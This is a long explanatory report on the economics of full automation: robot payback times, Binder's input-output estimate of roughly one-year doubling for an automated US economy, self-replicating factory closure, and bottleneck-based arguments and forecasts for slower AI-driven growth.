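|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 100% | 100% | $0 | 6 weeks |
| $100,000 | 100% | 100% | $0 | 20 weeks |
| $30,000 | 50% | 50% | $0 | 24 weeks |
| $30,000 | 50% | 50% | $10 | 16 months |
| $100,000 | 50% | 50% | $10 | 4.6 years |

Supervision alone would bring a robot's running cost to $10 an hour if one person paid $30 an hour watched three robots. If the robot's output is worth only $15 an hour, supervision takes two-thirds of the saving. In the last row, the robot might wear out before it paid for itself.

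A robot run by today's best general model would never pay for itself. On the hardest real-robot tasks, Playground puts the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra at $115 per completed task, each of which takes 30 minutes, or $230 an hour. If the model finished nine tasks in ten, it would waste less time on failures, and each completed task would take about 3 minutes and cost about $12, but the hourly cost would stay almost the same. The price of computing also has to fall, or a cheaper model has to do most of the work. At $23 an hour, a $30,000 robot as fast as a person would pay for itself in about six months. That tenfold fall is quite possible, since the cost of a given level of AI ability has dropped quickly every year.

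Forethought makes a similar calculation for a $100,000 robot that does the work of six average American labourers, because it works day and night and is twice as skilled. The robot would earn back its price in about five months, but Forethought warns against treating this as the time in which the number of robots could double. A robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, companies would constantly need new factories and would have to recover their cost about ten times faster. Doubling in five months would also mean building those factories in weeks. A short payback time would give investors a strong reason to order more robots, but the factories and reducers would still take time to make.

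## How fast an automated economy could reproduce itself

Even if a robot pays for itself in six weeks, the economy takes longer to double, because the factories, mines and power stations the robot depends on have to double too. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast all of them could grow together. It calculates the maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. For a fully automated American economy, the paper finds a doubling time of about a year.

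### Why labour normally limits growth

Today, a company that builds a second factory also has to find a second set of workers. If it can't, the extra machines add little output.

Suppose an economy has equipment worth 300 and produces 100 a year, of which 15 replaces equipment that wears out. In the textbook model, output rises with the number of workers to the power of 0.65 and with the amount of equipment to the power of 0.35. Ten times as much equipment with the same number of workers would produce only 2.2 times as much output, but ten times as much equipment would wear out each year. Even if people reinvested everything, growth would stop once output reached about 278, because all of it would go to replacing worn-out equipment. Only more workers or better technology could raise output further.

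This is one reason rich countries reinvest so little. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

If robots and computers can do all the work, factories can make workers as well as machines. Doubling both doubles output, so reinvestment keeps producing the same percentage growth. Economists usually say that a country with the most advanced technology needs new ideas to keep growing, but Binder points out that this assumes workers can't be manufactured. In standard models, new ideas would make growth faster still. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that a larger economy also innovates more, so growth speeds up once labour can expand along with everything else. Binder leaves this effect out, so the growth rate in his calculation stays constant.

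### Closure and NASA's lunar factory

An economy can grow this way only if it can make nearly everything it uses. Closure is the share of its own parts and inputs that a production system can make. The best-known study of closure is a design for a self-copying factory on the Moon, which a team working for NASA drew up in the summer of 1980 and published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982).

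A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed" to the Moon. Robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to pave a circular platform 120 metres across. Other robots would dig up soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements. One section of the factory would turn these into parts, and another would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply 1.7 megawatts of power. After a year of setup, the factory would produce 100 tons of its own components every year, enough for one complete copy.

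*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that the team assumed both the one-year copying time and the 100-ton mass rather than working them out from a detailed design. It chose 100 tons because NASA could plausibly land that much on the Moon, earlier studies had arrived at similar figures, and many subsystems could not shrink much further without a redesign. The study is therefore useful for its account of what a factory needs to copy itself, but it is not evidence that copying would take a year.

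Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish closure in matter, energy and information. To reproduce itself, a factory has to make every part, generate enough power and control every process. It also has to make enough of each part, fast enough.

If the factory can't make ball bearings, engineers can add a machine that does, but the factory must then also make that machine's parts, some of which may need still more machines. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires 0.8 new kinds on average. The list then grows to a total of 1,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …), or 5,000 kinds. If each kind required an average of one or more new kinds, the list would grow without limit.

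Earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves had found that 90 to 96 percent closure was achievable. Earth would have to supply the rest, which engineers called "vitamin parts" and which were light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team aimed for full closure in materials, parts and energy, and its design included a chip plant weighing 7 tons. That now looks very optimistic, because a single machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs more than the team's entire seed.

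The team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. More than 90 percent closure in materials would take 2 to 14 kilograms. Full closure would take 45 kilograms if the factory used only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 kilograms if it used the 84 elements that American industry uses. Even Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might be cheaper. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper on lunar machines, still treats near-complete closure as the most critical issue.

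Exponential growth can stop if factories must import even a small share of their parts. A 100-ton factory with 96 percent closure needs 4 tons of imported parts for each copy. Ten doublings produce 1,023 new factories and use 4,092 tons of imports, half of them in the last doubling. If Earth can send only 400 tons a year, the factories can make at most 100 copies a year, however many already exist. The same would happen on Earth if robots could build everything except their own chips and the chip plants did not expand.

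Human industry as a whole already has full closure, since its machines make all the machines it uses. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient part of it could be. An automated economy would therefore copy itself as a network of mines, smelters, power stations, chip plants, toolmakers and robot factories, rather than as individual robots.

### The growth rate of a single sector

The simplest calculation treats the whole network as one plant. Suppose the plant is worth 100 and produces 70 worth of new plant a year, after paying for its inputs and replacing what wears out. If the new plant starts work immediately, the growth rate is 70 / 100, or 0.70 a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate, which is 0.693 / 0.70, or 0.99 years.

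Real plant takes time to build. The construction lag, L, is the delay between committing materials to new plant and getting output from it. Plant that starts work today comes from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). If r is the growth rate without any delay, the growth rate with the delay is

g = r × e^(−gL)

Because g appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is by trial and error. With r = 0.70 and a lag of half a year, a guess of 0.50 makes the right-hand side 0.55, which is above the guess, and a guess of 0.60 makes it 0.52, which is below. The two sides are equal at about 0.54, so a half-year lag lengthens the doubling time from 0.99 to 1.3 years.

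The table shows the effect of longer lags, and of a plant that is twice as productive.

| Construction lag | Growth and doubling time if r = 0.70 | Growth and doubling time if r = 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.40 (0.5 years) |
| 6 months | 0.54 (1.3 years) | 0.90 (0.8 years) |
| 1 year | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| 2 years | 0.35 (2.0 years) | 0.51 (1.4 years) |

The faster an economy grows, the more a given construction delay slows its growth. If construction takes two years, doubling the plant's productivity raises the growth rate by only 46 percent. Once production is highly efficient, faster construction raises growth more than further gains in efficiency do.

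The lag in the formula is an average. If a factory takes a year to build and the builders add materials at a steady pace, the first materials are in place a year before the factory is finished and the last ones only just before, so the average lag is about six months. A lag of two years therefore means a project takes about four years to build.

### From one sector to many

A real economy makes many products that depend on one another. Steelmaking uses electricity, power stations contain steel, and both need machinery. In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

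With such tables, the calculation becomes

(I − A − D) x = g B x

- x is a list of how much each sector produces in a year.
- A records what each sector uses up for every dollar of output, such as the steel that goes into a car.
- D records what it needs to replace worn-out equipment and buildings, also per dollar of output.
- B records the equipment and buildings it must already have in order to produce a dollar of output a year.
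- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged.
- g is the growth rate, which is the same for every sector.

The left side is how much of each product remains after subtracting what is used up in production and lost to wear. The right side is how much new equipment and building the economy needs for every sector to grow at the rate g. The economy grows fastest with one particular mix of products, in which none piles up unused or runs short.

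An example with two sectors can be solved by hand. One sector makes machinery, and its output is x₁. It needs $1 of machinery in place for each dollar of yearly output and uses up 40 cents of materials. The other sector makes materials, and its output is x₂. It needs $2 of machinery for each dollar of yearly output and uses up 20 cents of its own materials. A tenth of all machinery wears out each year. The equations are

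Machinery: x₁ − 0.1x₁ − 0.2x₂ = g × (x₁ + 2x₂)

Materials: x₂ − 0.4x₁ − 0.2x₂ = 0

The right side of the materials equation is zero because materials get used up and never become equipment. The equation gives x₂ = 0.5x₁, so an economy that makes machinery worth 100 a year needs materials worth 50. To produce both, it must have machinery worth 100 + 2 × 50, or 200. Of the 100 it makes each year, 20 replaces worn-out machinery and 80 is new. The growth rate is 80 / 200, or 0.40 a year, and output doubles every 1.7 years.

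If this economy made materials worth 100 instead of 50, it would need machinery worth 300 and would have to replace 30 of that each year. Its machinery would grow by only 70 / 300, or 23 percent a year, while unused materials piled up. An economy with the wrong mix of industries therefore grows more slowly than its technology allows.

Working hours have an even larger effect. If every machine ran twice as many hours a week, machinery worth only 100 could produce the same output. If machines wear out with age, the economy would replace 10 a year, have 90 left over and grow at 0.90 a year, more than twice as fast as before. If they wear out with use, it would still replace 20 a year and grow at 0.80 a year.

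### Binder's results for the United States

Binder solves the same equation with 398 sectors. His figures for what each sector buys come from the US government's 2017 tables. Other official statistics give the value of each sector's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. He includes public roads, water systems and power companies because private industry couldn't operate without them. The total comes to about $34 trillion.

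Binder then adds two sectors to replace human workers. One makes robot bodies for $30,000 each, and each body does the work of about four full-time employees. The other runs data centres. He bases the computing needed to replace each worker on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second could plausibly match a human brain. One server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and on that estimate it replaces about 130 workers.

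The results depend heavily on how many hours the equipment runs, so Binder uses four levels. "Current" is how plants operate now. "Full production" means no idle machines during existing shifts. "Emergency" means running around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. "Nonstop" means running all 168 hours of every week. The table gives annual growth rates as he adds each cost in turn.

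| Costs included | Current | Full production | Emergency | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the emergency and nonstop levels, since robots could do maintenance faster than people but machines would still have to cool down. Accounting for every cost except consumption, he estimates that it would grow at a rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year and double in 9 months to 1.2 years. Consumption would lengthen the doubling time to between 1.2 and 2.2 years.

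At Binder's prices, replacing every worker with robots and computing slows growth only slightly. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth at the emergency level falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. In a later article, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which seems inconsistent with these figures.

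Such an increase is not far-fetched. Binder's assumptions put the computing for an hour of human work at about 50 cents, while GPT-6.2 Astra costs $230 an hour on the hardest robot tasks. An economy this automated would presumably have more efficient models. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000, so the true computing needs could be far higher or lower than the central estimate.

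**Construction lags.** Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, the latter corresponding to about a year of construction. This is cautious, because he thinks robot crews working day and night could build a factory in three to six months. Growth would stay rapid even if construction were very slow. Before accounting for mining costs, raising the average delay for buildings from six months to two years cuts growth at the emergency level from 0.66 to 0.48. The effect is limited because buildings make up only about half of the capital.

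**Consumption.** To estimate how much output people would consume, Binder uses a standard economic model of saving:

g = (m − ρ) / η

Here m is the maximum growth rate, ρ is how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait for it, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. If η is high, people who expect to be rich soon see little point in saving now. Binder's figures correspond to ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5. Published estimates of η mostly fall between 1 and 2. If η were 2, growth at the emergency level would be about 0.25 and output would double every 2.8 years.

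Competition could push owners to save more than the model predicts. Suppose two countries start at the same size and can both grow at 0.80 a year if they reinvest everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

### How far to trust the data

The results don't depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the calculation with free labour for other rich countries, using less detailed tables with 45 sectors. Growth ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable. For the United States, it was 0.54 using these tables, slightly below the 0.61 using the detailed ones.

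Binder uses 398 sectors, but official figures on equipment and buildings cover only about 70 broad industries, so each sector is given the average for its industry. A chip plant, for example, gets the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry. If an essential product needs far more capital than other products in its industry, or its production takes far longer to expand, the average hides the difference.

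Chips are the most worrying possible bottleneck. One reader suggested that the need to double advanced chip production every year might be the main obstacle to rapid growth. Binder replied that chips account for a small share of the capital, and that an economy could make up for slow construction by building more chip plants earlier. He added that he had not looked into chips in detail and might be missing a bottleneck inside a larger sector. His reply works if more money and machinery can always produce more chip plants, but it is weaker if the plants, as with vitamin parts, depend on a few highly specialized suppliers that can't expand that fast.

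### A ceiling with fixed technology

Binder's growth rate is the fastest an economy could grow if it had automated all the work it needs, used today's production methods and already had the right mix of industries. It doesn't predict when AI will be able to do all this work, or whether anyone will build such an economy.

In the fastest-growing version of the economy, construction rises from 4.7 percent of output today to 19.5 percent, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Robots make up 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, because prices would change. Shifting to this mix of industries would take several years, though *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the amount of initial outside investment affects when rapid growth begins, not how fast it eventually becomes.

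The growth rate also describes physical output, not gross domestic product (GDP). If machines became extremely cheap, a thousandfold increase in their number might raise GDP by a much smaller factor. Physical output is the better measure for questions such as how many houses or weapons a country can build.

Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. Construction lags and mining costs seem too small to explain slow growth on their own. Even the lowest growth rate in the table, 0.23 a year, means doubling every three years instead of every 20 to 25. But growth could still be slow under full automation if a government limited construction or owners decided they had enough factories. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) argues more generally that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does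 very little to show how likely it is.

### Faster growth from other production methods

The ceiling depends on how factories make things, and their current methods suit expensive workers and cheap capital. Later in the series, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if companies chose the best existing methods for a world of cheap robots. His central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. This estimate leaves out consumption, and with the same saving model as before, the doubling time would be roughly 7 to 14 months.

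He considers four changes.

1. Companies stop paying for things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs.
2. AI brings average plants closer to the best ones.
3. Companies build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years will see output grow a billionfold in its lifetime, so almost all of its useful life comes when it hardly matters.
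4. Companies use more robots and less specialized machinery, because robots have become the cheaper option.

Of the four changes, Binder is most confident about dropping what only people need. With the construction lags he thinks AI could achieve, that change brings growth at the emergency level to 0.88 a year, and all four together bring it to between 1.28 and 1.41.

Binder considers the other three changes more uncertain. Nobody has directly measured whether better-run plants save mainly labour or also save equipment and materials, and labour savings would hardly matter once labour is cheap. The limits on how much cheaper each type of equipment could become are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. Binder gets the figures for using more robots by extrapolating from studies of small wage changes to a fall in wages of more than 90 percent, and he says these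 figures should not be taken too seriously.

Historical data provide another way to estimate the benefit of using less machinery. For 70 years, American companies have replaced workers with equipment. This raised output per worker but also raised the amount of capital used per unit of output, so the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and much more machinery.

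Binder therefore included methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as options in the calculation. He could do this for only 97 of the 398 sectors, because most products, such as computers, have changed too much to compare. Using only the products he could compare in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, and leaving out what only people need, he found growth of 1.12 a year. Adding less comparable products, better management and cheaper equipment raised this to between 1.69 and 1.84.

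The lower figure is much better supported. The higher one relies on comparing inflation-adjusted product values across decades, and on assuming that the gap between average and excellent plants was as wide in 1947 as it is now. Binder also did not recalculate the cost of mining for these older methods, which may use different materials.

### Rougher estimates that reach a similar answer

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought get a doubling time of about a year from two much simpler calculations. The first compares the value American manufacturers added in 2022, $2.6 trillion, with the physical capital they used, $5.4 trillion. (Forethought prints both figures in billions but must mean trillions.) At that pace, factories would take about two years to produce their own value, or 1.4 years if they continually reinvested what they made.

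Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. Factories take time to build, and part of the value pays for human labour that robots would have to replace. They expect running the factories day and night to more than make up for this, and better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less. The improvement they expect from management is far larger than Binder's estimate of 12 to 15 percent. The calculation also covers only manufacturing, but new factories need power stations and mines too.

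Their other calculation, to which they give less weight, starts with the robot that pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to a doubling time of one to two years to allow for the cost of new factories. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because perhaps half the cost of a robot today is for human thinking that AI could do more cheaply.

Forethought is not entirely consistent about how long an automated economy would take to reproduce itself. The main text gives "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". To support the longer figure, Forethought notes that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years. But those industries could draw materials, machines and workers from a much larger, slowly growing economy, whereas an automated economy would have to double its suppliers at the same time.

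The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it looks because their work was not fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting that it compare factories' output with their value, and Arnscheidt also did much of the early work on Binder's project.

Hanson's estimate of 18 months is more independent, since he published it more than two decades earlier and used no input-output tables. But his model allows for better technology and ignores wear and construction lags, while Binder's leaves out better technology and includes wear and lags, so their similar answers may be partly a coincidence. Binder also lists a 2023 review of growth models by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek among the work that fits his result. Like all the others, it assumes full automation.

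## Tasks that stay slow or human, and the case for modest growth

Binder's calculation leaves no necessary work for people. Many economists doubt that an economy will reach that point, and they expect whatever work remains to hold back the rest of the economy. A bottleneck task is necessary for output, can't be replaced by another task, and improves slowly. If a human inspector has to approve every batch of a drug and can approve only ten a day, the factory can't release more than ten a day, even with a thousand more robots.

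Bottleneck tasks also become more expensive as other work gets cheaper. The economist William Baumol gave the example of a string quartet, which takes as many players and as many minutes to perform today as it did two centuries ago. Musicians earn far more than they did then, because otherwise they would take jobs in industries where productivity has soared. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Tasks that don't improve take up a growing share of spending, so they increasingly slow the growth of the whole economy.

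### The ceiling that a slow task sets

Economists usually describe how tasks combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (w₁ × y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂ × y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, y₁ and y₂ are the quantities of each task, and w₁ and w₂ are the tasks' weights, which add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the textbook model with powers of 0.65 and 0.35, in which enough machines can make up for any shortage of workers. If σ is between 0 and 1, more of one task raises output, but only up to a limit.

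At σ = 0.5 both powers equal −1, and with two groups of tasks the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (w₁ / y₁ + w₂ / y₂)

Suppose each group has a weight of one half and a starting productivity of 1, so output is also 1. If AI makes the first group ten times as productive, output rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82, and the group that hasn't improved now accounts for 91 percent of all spending. Even unlimited progress in the first group would only double output. If the tasks that don't improve have a weight of one twentieth, output can rise at most twentyfold. The same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, limits the speed of a research project that has to wait for experiments.

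For other elasticities, the ceiling is (1 / w)^(σ / (1 − σ)), where w is the weight of the tasks that don't improve.

| Weight of tasks that don't improve | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| One fifth | 1.7 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| One twentieth | 2.7 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| One hundredth | 4.6 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

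The right value of σ is uncertain. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Hanson's model implicitly uses 1, so its output could keep growing 31 percent a year with a twentieth of the weight still on human labour. At 0.5, the twentyfold ceiling would eventually limit that growth unless people also got better at their tasks or became more numerous.

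### What past automation suggests

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. In their model, AI can take over both production and research. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes the result, growth stays bounded by the sectors that are hard to improve. Growth could still explode if AI automates everything. The model shows what could happen but doesn't measure how fast automation proceeds.

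Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to fill that gap with American data. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines took over each one. For private business as a whole, they estimate that the automated share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Machines got better at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, there would have been essentially no productivity growth since then, because the tasks left to people would have held back the rest of production. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary and ChatGPT's estimates the weakest part of the work. Even if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, stopping it in 1950 would have eliminated at least 45 percent of productivity growth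 since then.

They then estimate the effect of perfectly automating part of the economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited productivity in software's tasks would raise GDP by only 2 percent at σ = 0.5. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which makes up about a third of GDP, would raise it by 50 percent. If that happened within ten years, it would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth.

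Finally, Jones and Tonetti simulate the future from 2020 onward, with three assumptions about the last few tasks.

- If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes.
- If people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, growth ends up at 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, and all income goes to labour.
- If the human share shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, growth also explodes.

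For the first 75 years, the three paths are almost identical. Growth in output per person rises from 1.4 percent a year to 1.8 percent in 2040 and 2.4 percent in 2060. By then, people are 19 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration.

A richer economy grows faster, but the explosion is slow because growth starts from a low rate. In a simplified version of the model, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about a third. If growth starts at 1.4 percent a year, output becomes infinite after 178 years.

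Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to 70 years of ordinary automation, so it describes AI that continues the historical trend. A superintelligent AI with robots would break that trend. When they raise research productivity by 25 percent, the gain in output per person by 2040 rises from 4 to 22 percent. Their model therefore gives little reason to expect slow growth after a much larger jump in research ability.

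The best-known low estimate has a similar limitation. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over, about 4.6 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that he lowered the estimate to less than 0.53 percent because some tasks are hard for AI to learn, for example when there is no clear measure of success. Binder objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for a decade. Even for AI of that period, the result depends heavily on the inputs. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got an effect about ten times as large.

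### How much growth fits under the ceiling

The ceilings in the table assume that people keep doing their old jobs. Binder points out that if humans must still handle one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can help with it, so output could grow twentyfold before a shortage of people limited it. This holds even if tasks must be done in fixed proportions, so that extra output from the other tasks can't replace the human one. If workers can move and σ is 0.5, the gains from moving workers and from substituting between tasks multiply, and an economy that began with its workers spread evenly over all tasks could grow 400-fold.

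Moving workers is harder than the arithmetic suggests, because an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. Korinek and colleagues find that only about one in seven unemployed Americans who get a new job switch between cognitive occupations (such as management and sales) and other occupations (such as construction and nursing assistance). An AI could help train new workers by coaching them, but some of the last tasks might require rare skills or a licence.

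Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks before output has grown twentyfold. In an economy that doubles every year, this leaves 4.3 years. Whether that is enough depends on why the tasks stayed human. Engineers might well fix a robot's fingers in that time, but a law requiring a human signature could last much longer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that human checking of AI's work is the ultimate bottleneck, even if it is only 1 percent of the work. At σ = 0.5, a 1 percent weight would still allow a hundredfold increase in output.

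An economy with an upper limit on its size can also grow extremely fast before reaching it. A twentyfold increase over ten years is growth of 35 percent a year, above the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the opposite case in AI research, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly and those tasks come to determine how fast research advances.

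In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI workers could multiply quickly enough for explosive growth without any new technology. They estimate that the computing for one worker would cost about $15,000, based on the same uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power that Binder uses. At that price, growth would exceed 30 percent a year if people saved more than about a fifth of output, as they already do in many countries. The calculation assumes that computing alone can replace a worker, so it leaves out the cost of robots.

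They weigh nine objections:

1. Regulation slows the use of AI.
2. Production needs inputs that investment cannot expand, such as land.
3. Technology and automation advance slowly.
4. Developers have trouble making AI do what people want.
5. Research turns out to be harder than expected.
6. Productivity statistics miss the gains.
7. People prefer goods and services made by other people.
8. Earlier technological revolutions did not speed up growth.
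9. Physical laws limit the size of the economy.

Many of these objections show that a limit exists, but not that it is low enough to matter. A shortage of land, for example, would prevent explosive growth only if it constrained production before output had grown much. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They are not more confident partly because their argument applies growth models to conditions that no economy has yet experienced.

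### Slow adoption

A task that AI can do will still be slow if people don't let AI do it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people usually take a long time to put new technology to use. After researchers build a capable model, companies have to turn it into reliable products, and workers, organizations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity is a good precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor until, decades later, they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

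Current figures fit either slow or fast adoption. According to Korinek and colleagues, 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, and only for a few of their tasks. In a survey in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five American workers said that by August 2026 AI was doing work they had once given to a colleague or contractor.

The model by Korinek and colleagues shows how much adoption matters. It calculates AI's share of the economy's work by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can do by the share of those tasks for which people use it. In their most extreme scenario for 2030, AI can do half of all tasks and people use it for 60 percent of those, so it performs 30 percent of the work. If people used it for only 20 percent of the tasks it can do, it would perform 10 percent of the work, less than in their middle scenario, where AI is much less capable.

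Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by only a few years, which matters little when the arrival of human-level AI is uncertain by decades. He thinks AI workers would spread more like skilled immigrants than like cars or railways, because a company could give them jobs without redesigning itself. This argument is most convincing for new factories, which AI could design for robots from the start, and less so for hospitals, schools and courts, where the existing organization and its rules determine who may do the work.

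### How assumptions turn into growth rates

Epoch AI's model of the world economy, GATE, produces some of the fastest growth. In *GATE* (2025), investment in computing makes AI more capable, so AI automates more tasks and raises output, leaving more to invest. Tasks are complements, with a default elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6. Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report growth above 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. When they made investors uncertain, reduced the returns to research and stopped displaced workers from changing tasks, growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

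The fast growth in the GATE model comes partly from generous assumptions. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, says the model assumes that every task eventually becomes automatable and that AI can replace human labour without robots. The model's recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. More broadly, they conclude from the model that bottlenecks are weaker than they had expected and that much larger investments in AI than today's could be justified.

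RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two extreme scenarios. In "Tool World," AI only assists people, while in "Agent World," it can replace any worker. Across 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, economic growth averages 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. The median in Agent World is lower, at 4.6 percent, because a few simulations with extremely fast growth raise the average.

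Agent World grows far more slowly than Binder's automated economy even though AI can replace everyone in both. One reason is that its people invest only 20 to 30 percent of output and put between 0.3 and 10 percent of output into computing. The number of agents that a given amount of computing can run varies by a factor of 1,000 between simulations and affects the result more than any other uncertain input. In about 2 percent of the simulations, agents are so few or so inefficient that Tool World ends up slightly ahead.

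The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues come from Anthropic's research institute and run only to 2030. They leave out advances in robotics, yet growth reaches 15.4 percent a year in the extreme scenario. Faster research contributes almost nothing by then, because physical tasks still limit it. Because of the cost disease, pay in occupations that AI does not directly affect ends up 34 percent higher than without AI, while pay in cognitive occupations ends up 11.5 percent lower. These scenarios and the Jones and Tonetti study share an author, Charles Jones, and both use a σ of 0.5, so they are not independent evidence on how strongly tasks limit one another.

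Forecasters expect much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent annual growth. Economists also considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can find their way around any home or factory. Their median forecast for 2050 in that scenario was 3.5 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

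At 3.5 percent a year, output doubles in 20 years, compared with about one year in Binder's calculation. The economists' reasons for caution included an ageing population and falling immigration, which would matter much less if robots could do workers' jobs. But the scenario covers only "most" tasks, and an economist who assumes a low σ could reasonably expect the rest to keep growth modest.

Growth forecasts also depend on when capable AI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports estimates from a panel of experts, forecasters and members of the public of when AGI would arrive and how AI would affect society overall. Someone who expects AGI only after 2050 could forecast modest growth until then and still accept Binder's account of what would follow.

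| Source | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Automation follows its historical trend; σ = 0.5 | 1.8% growth per person in 2040 |
| Potlogea and Ho, default | AI can do 30% of tasks without robots; σ ≈ 0.6 | More than 20% growth |
| Potlogea and Ho, with added obstacles | AI can do 40% of tasks; displaced workers can't switch | 12% growth |
| Sytsma, tools | AI only assists people | 2.0% average growth to 2045 |
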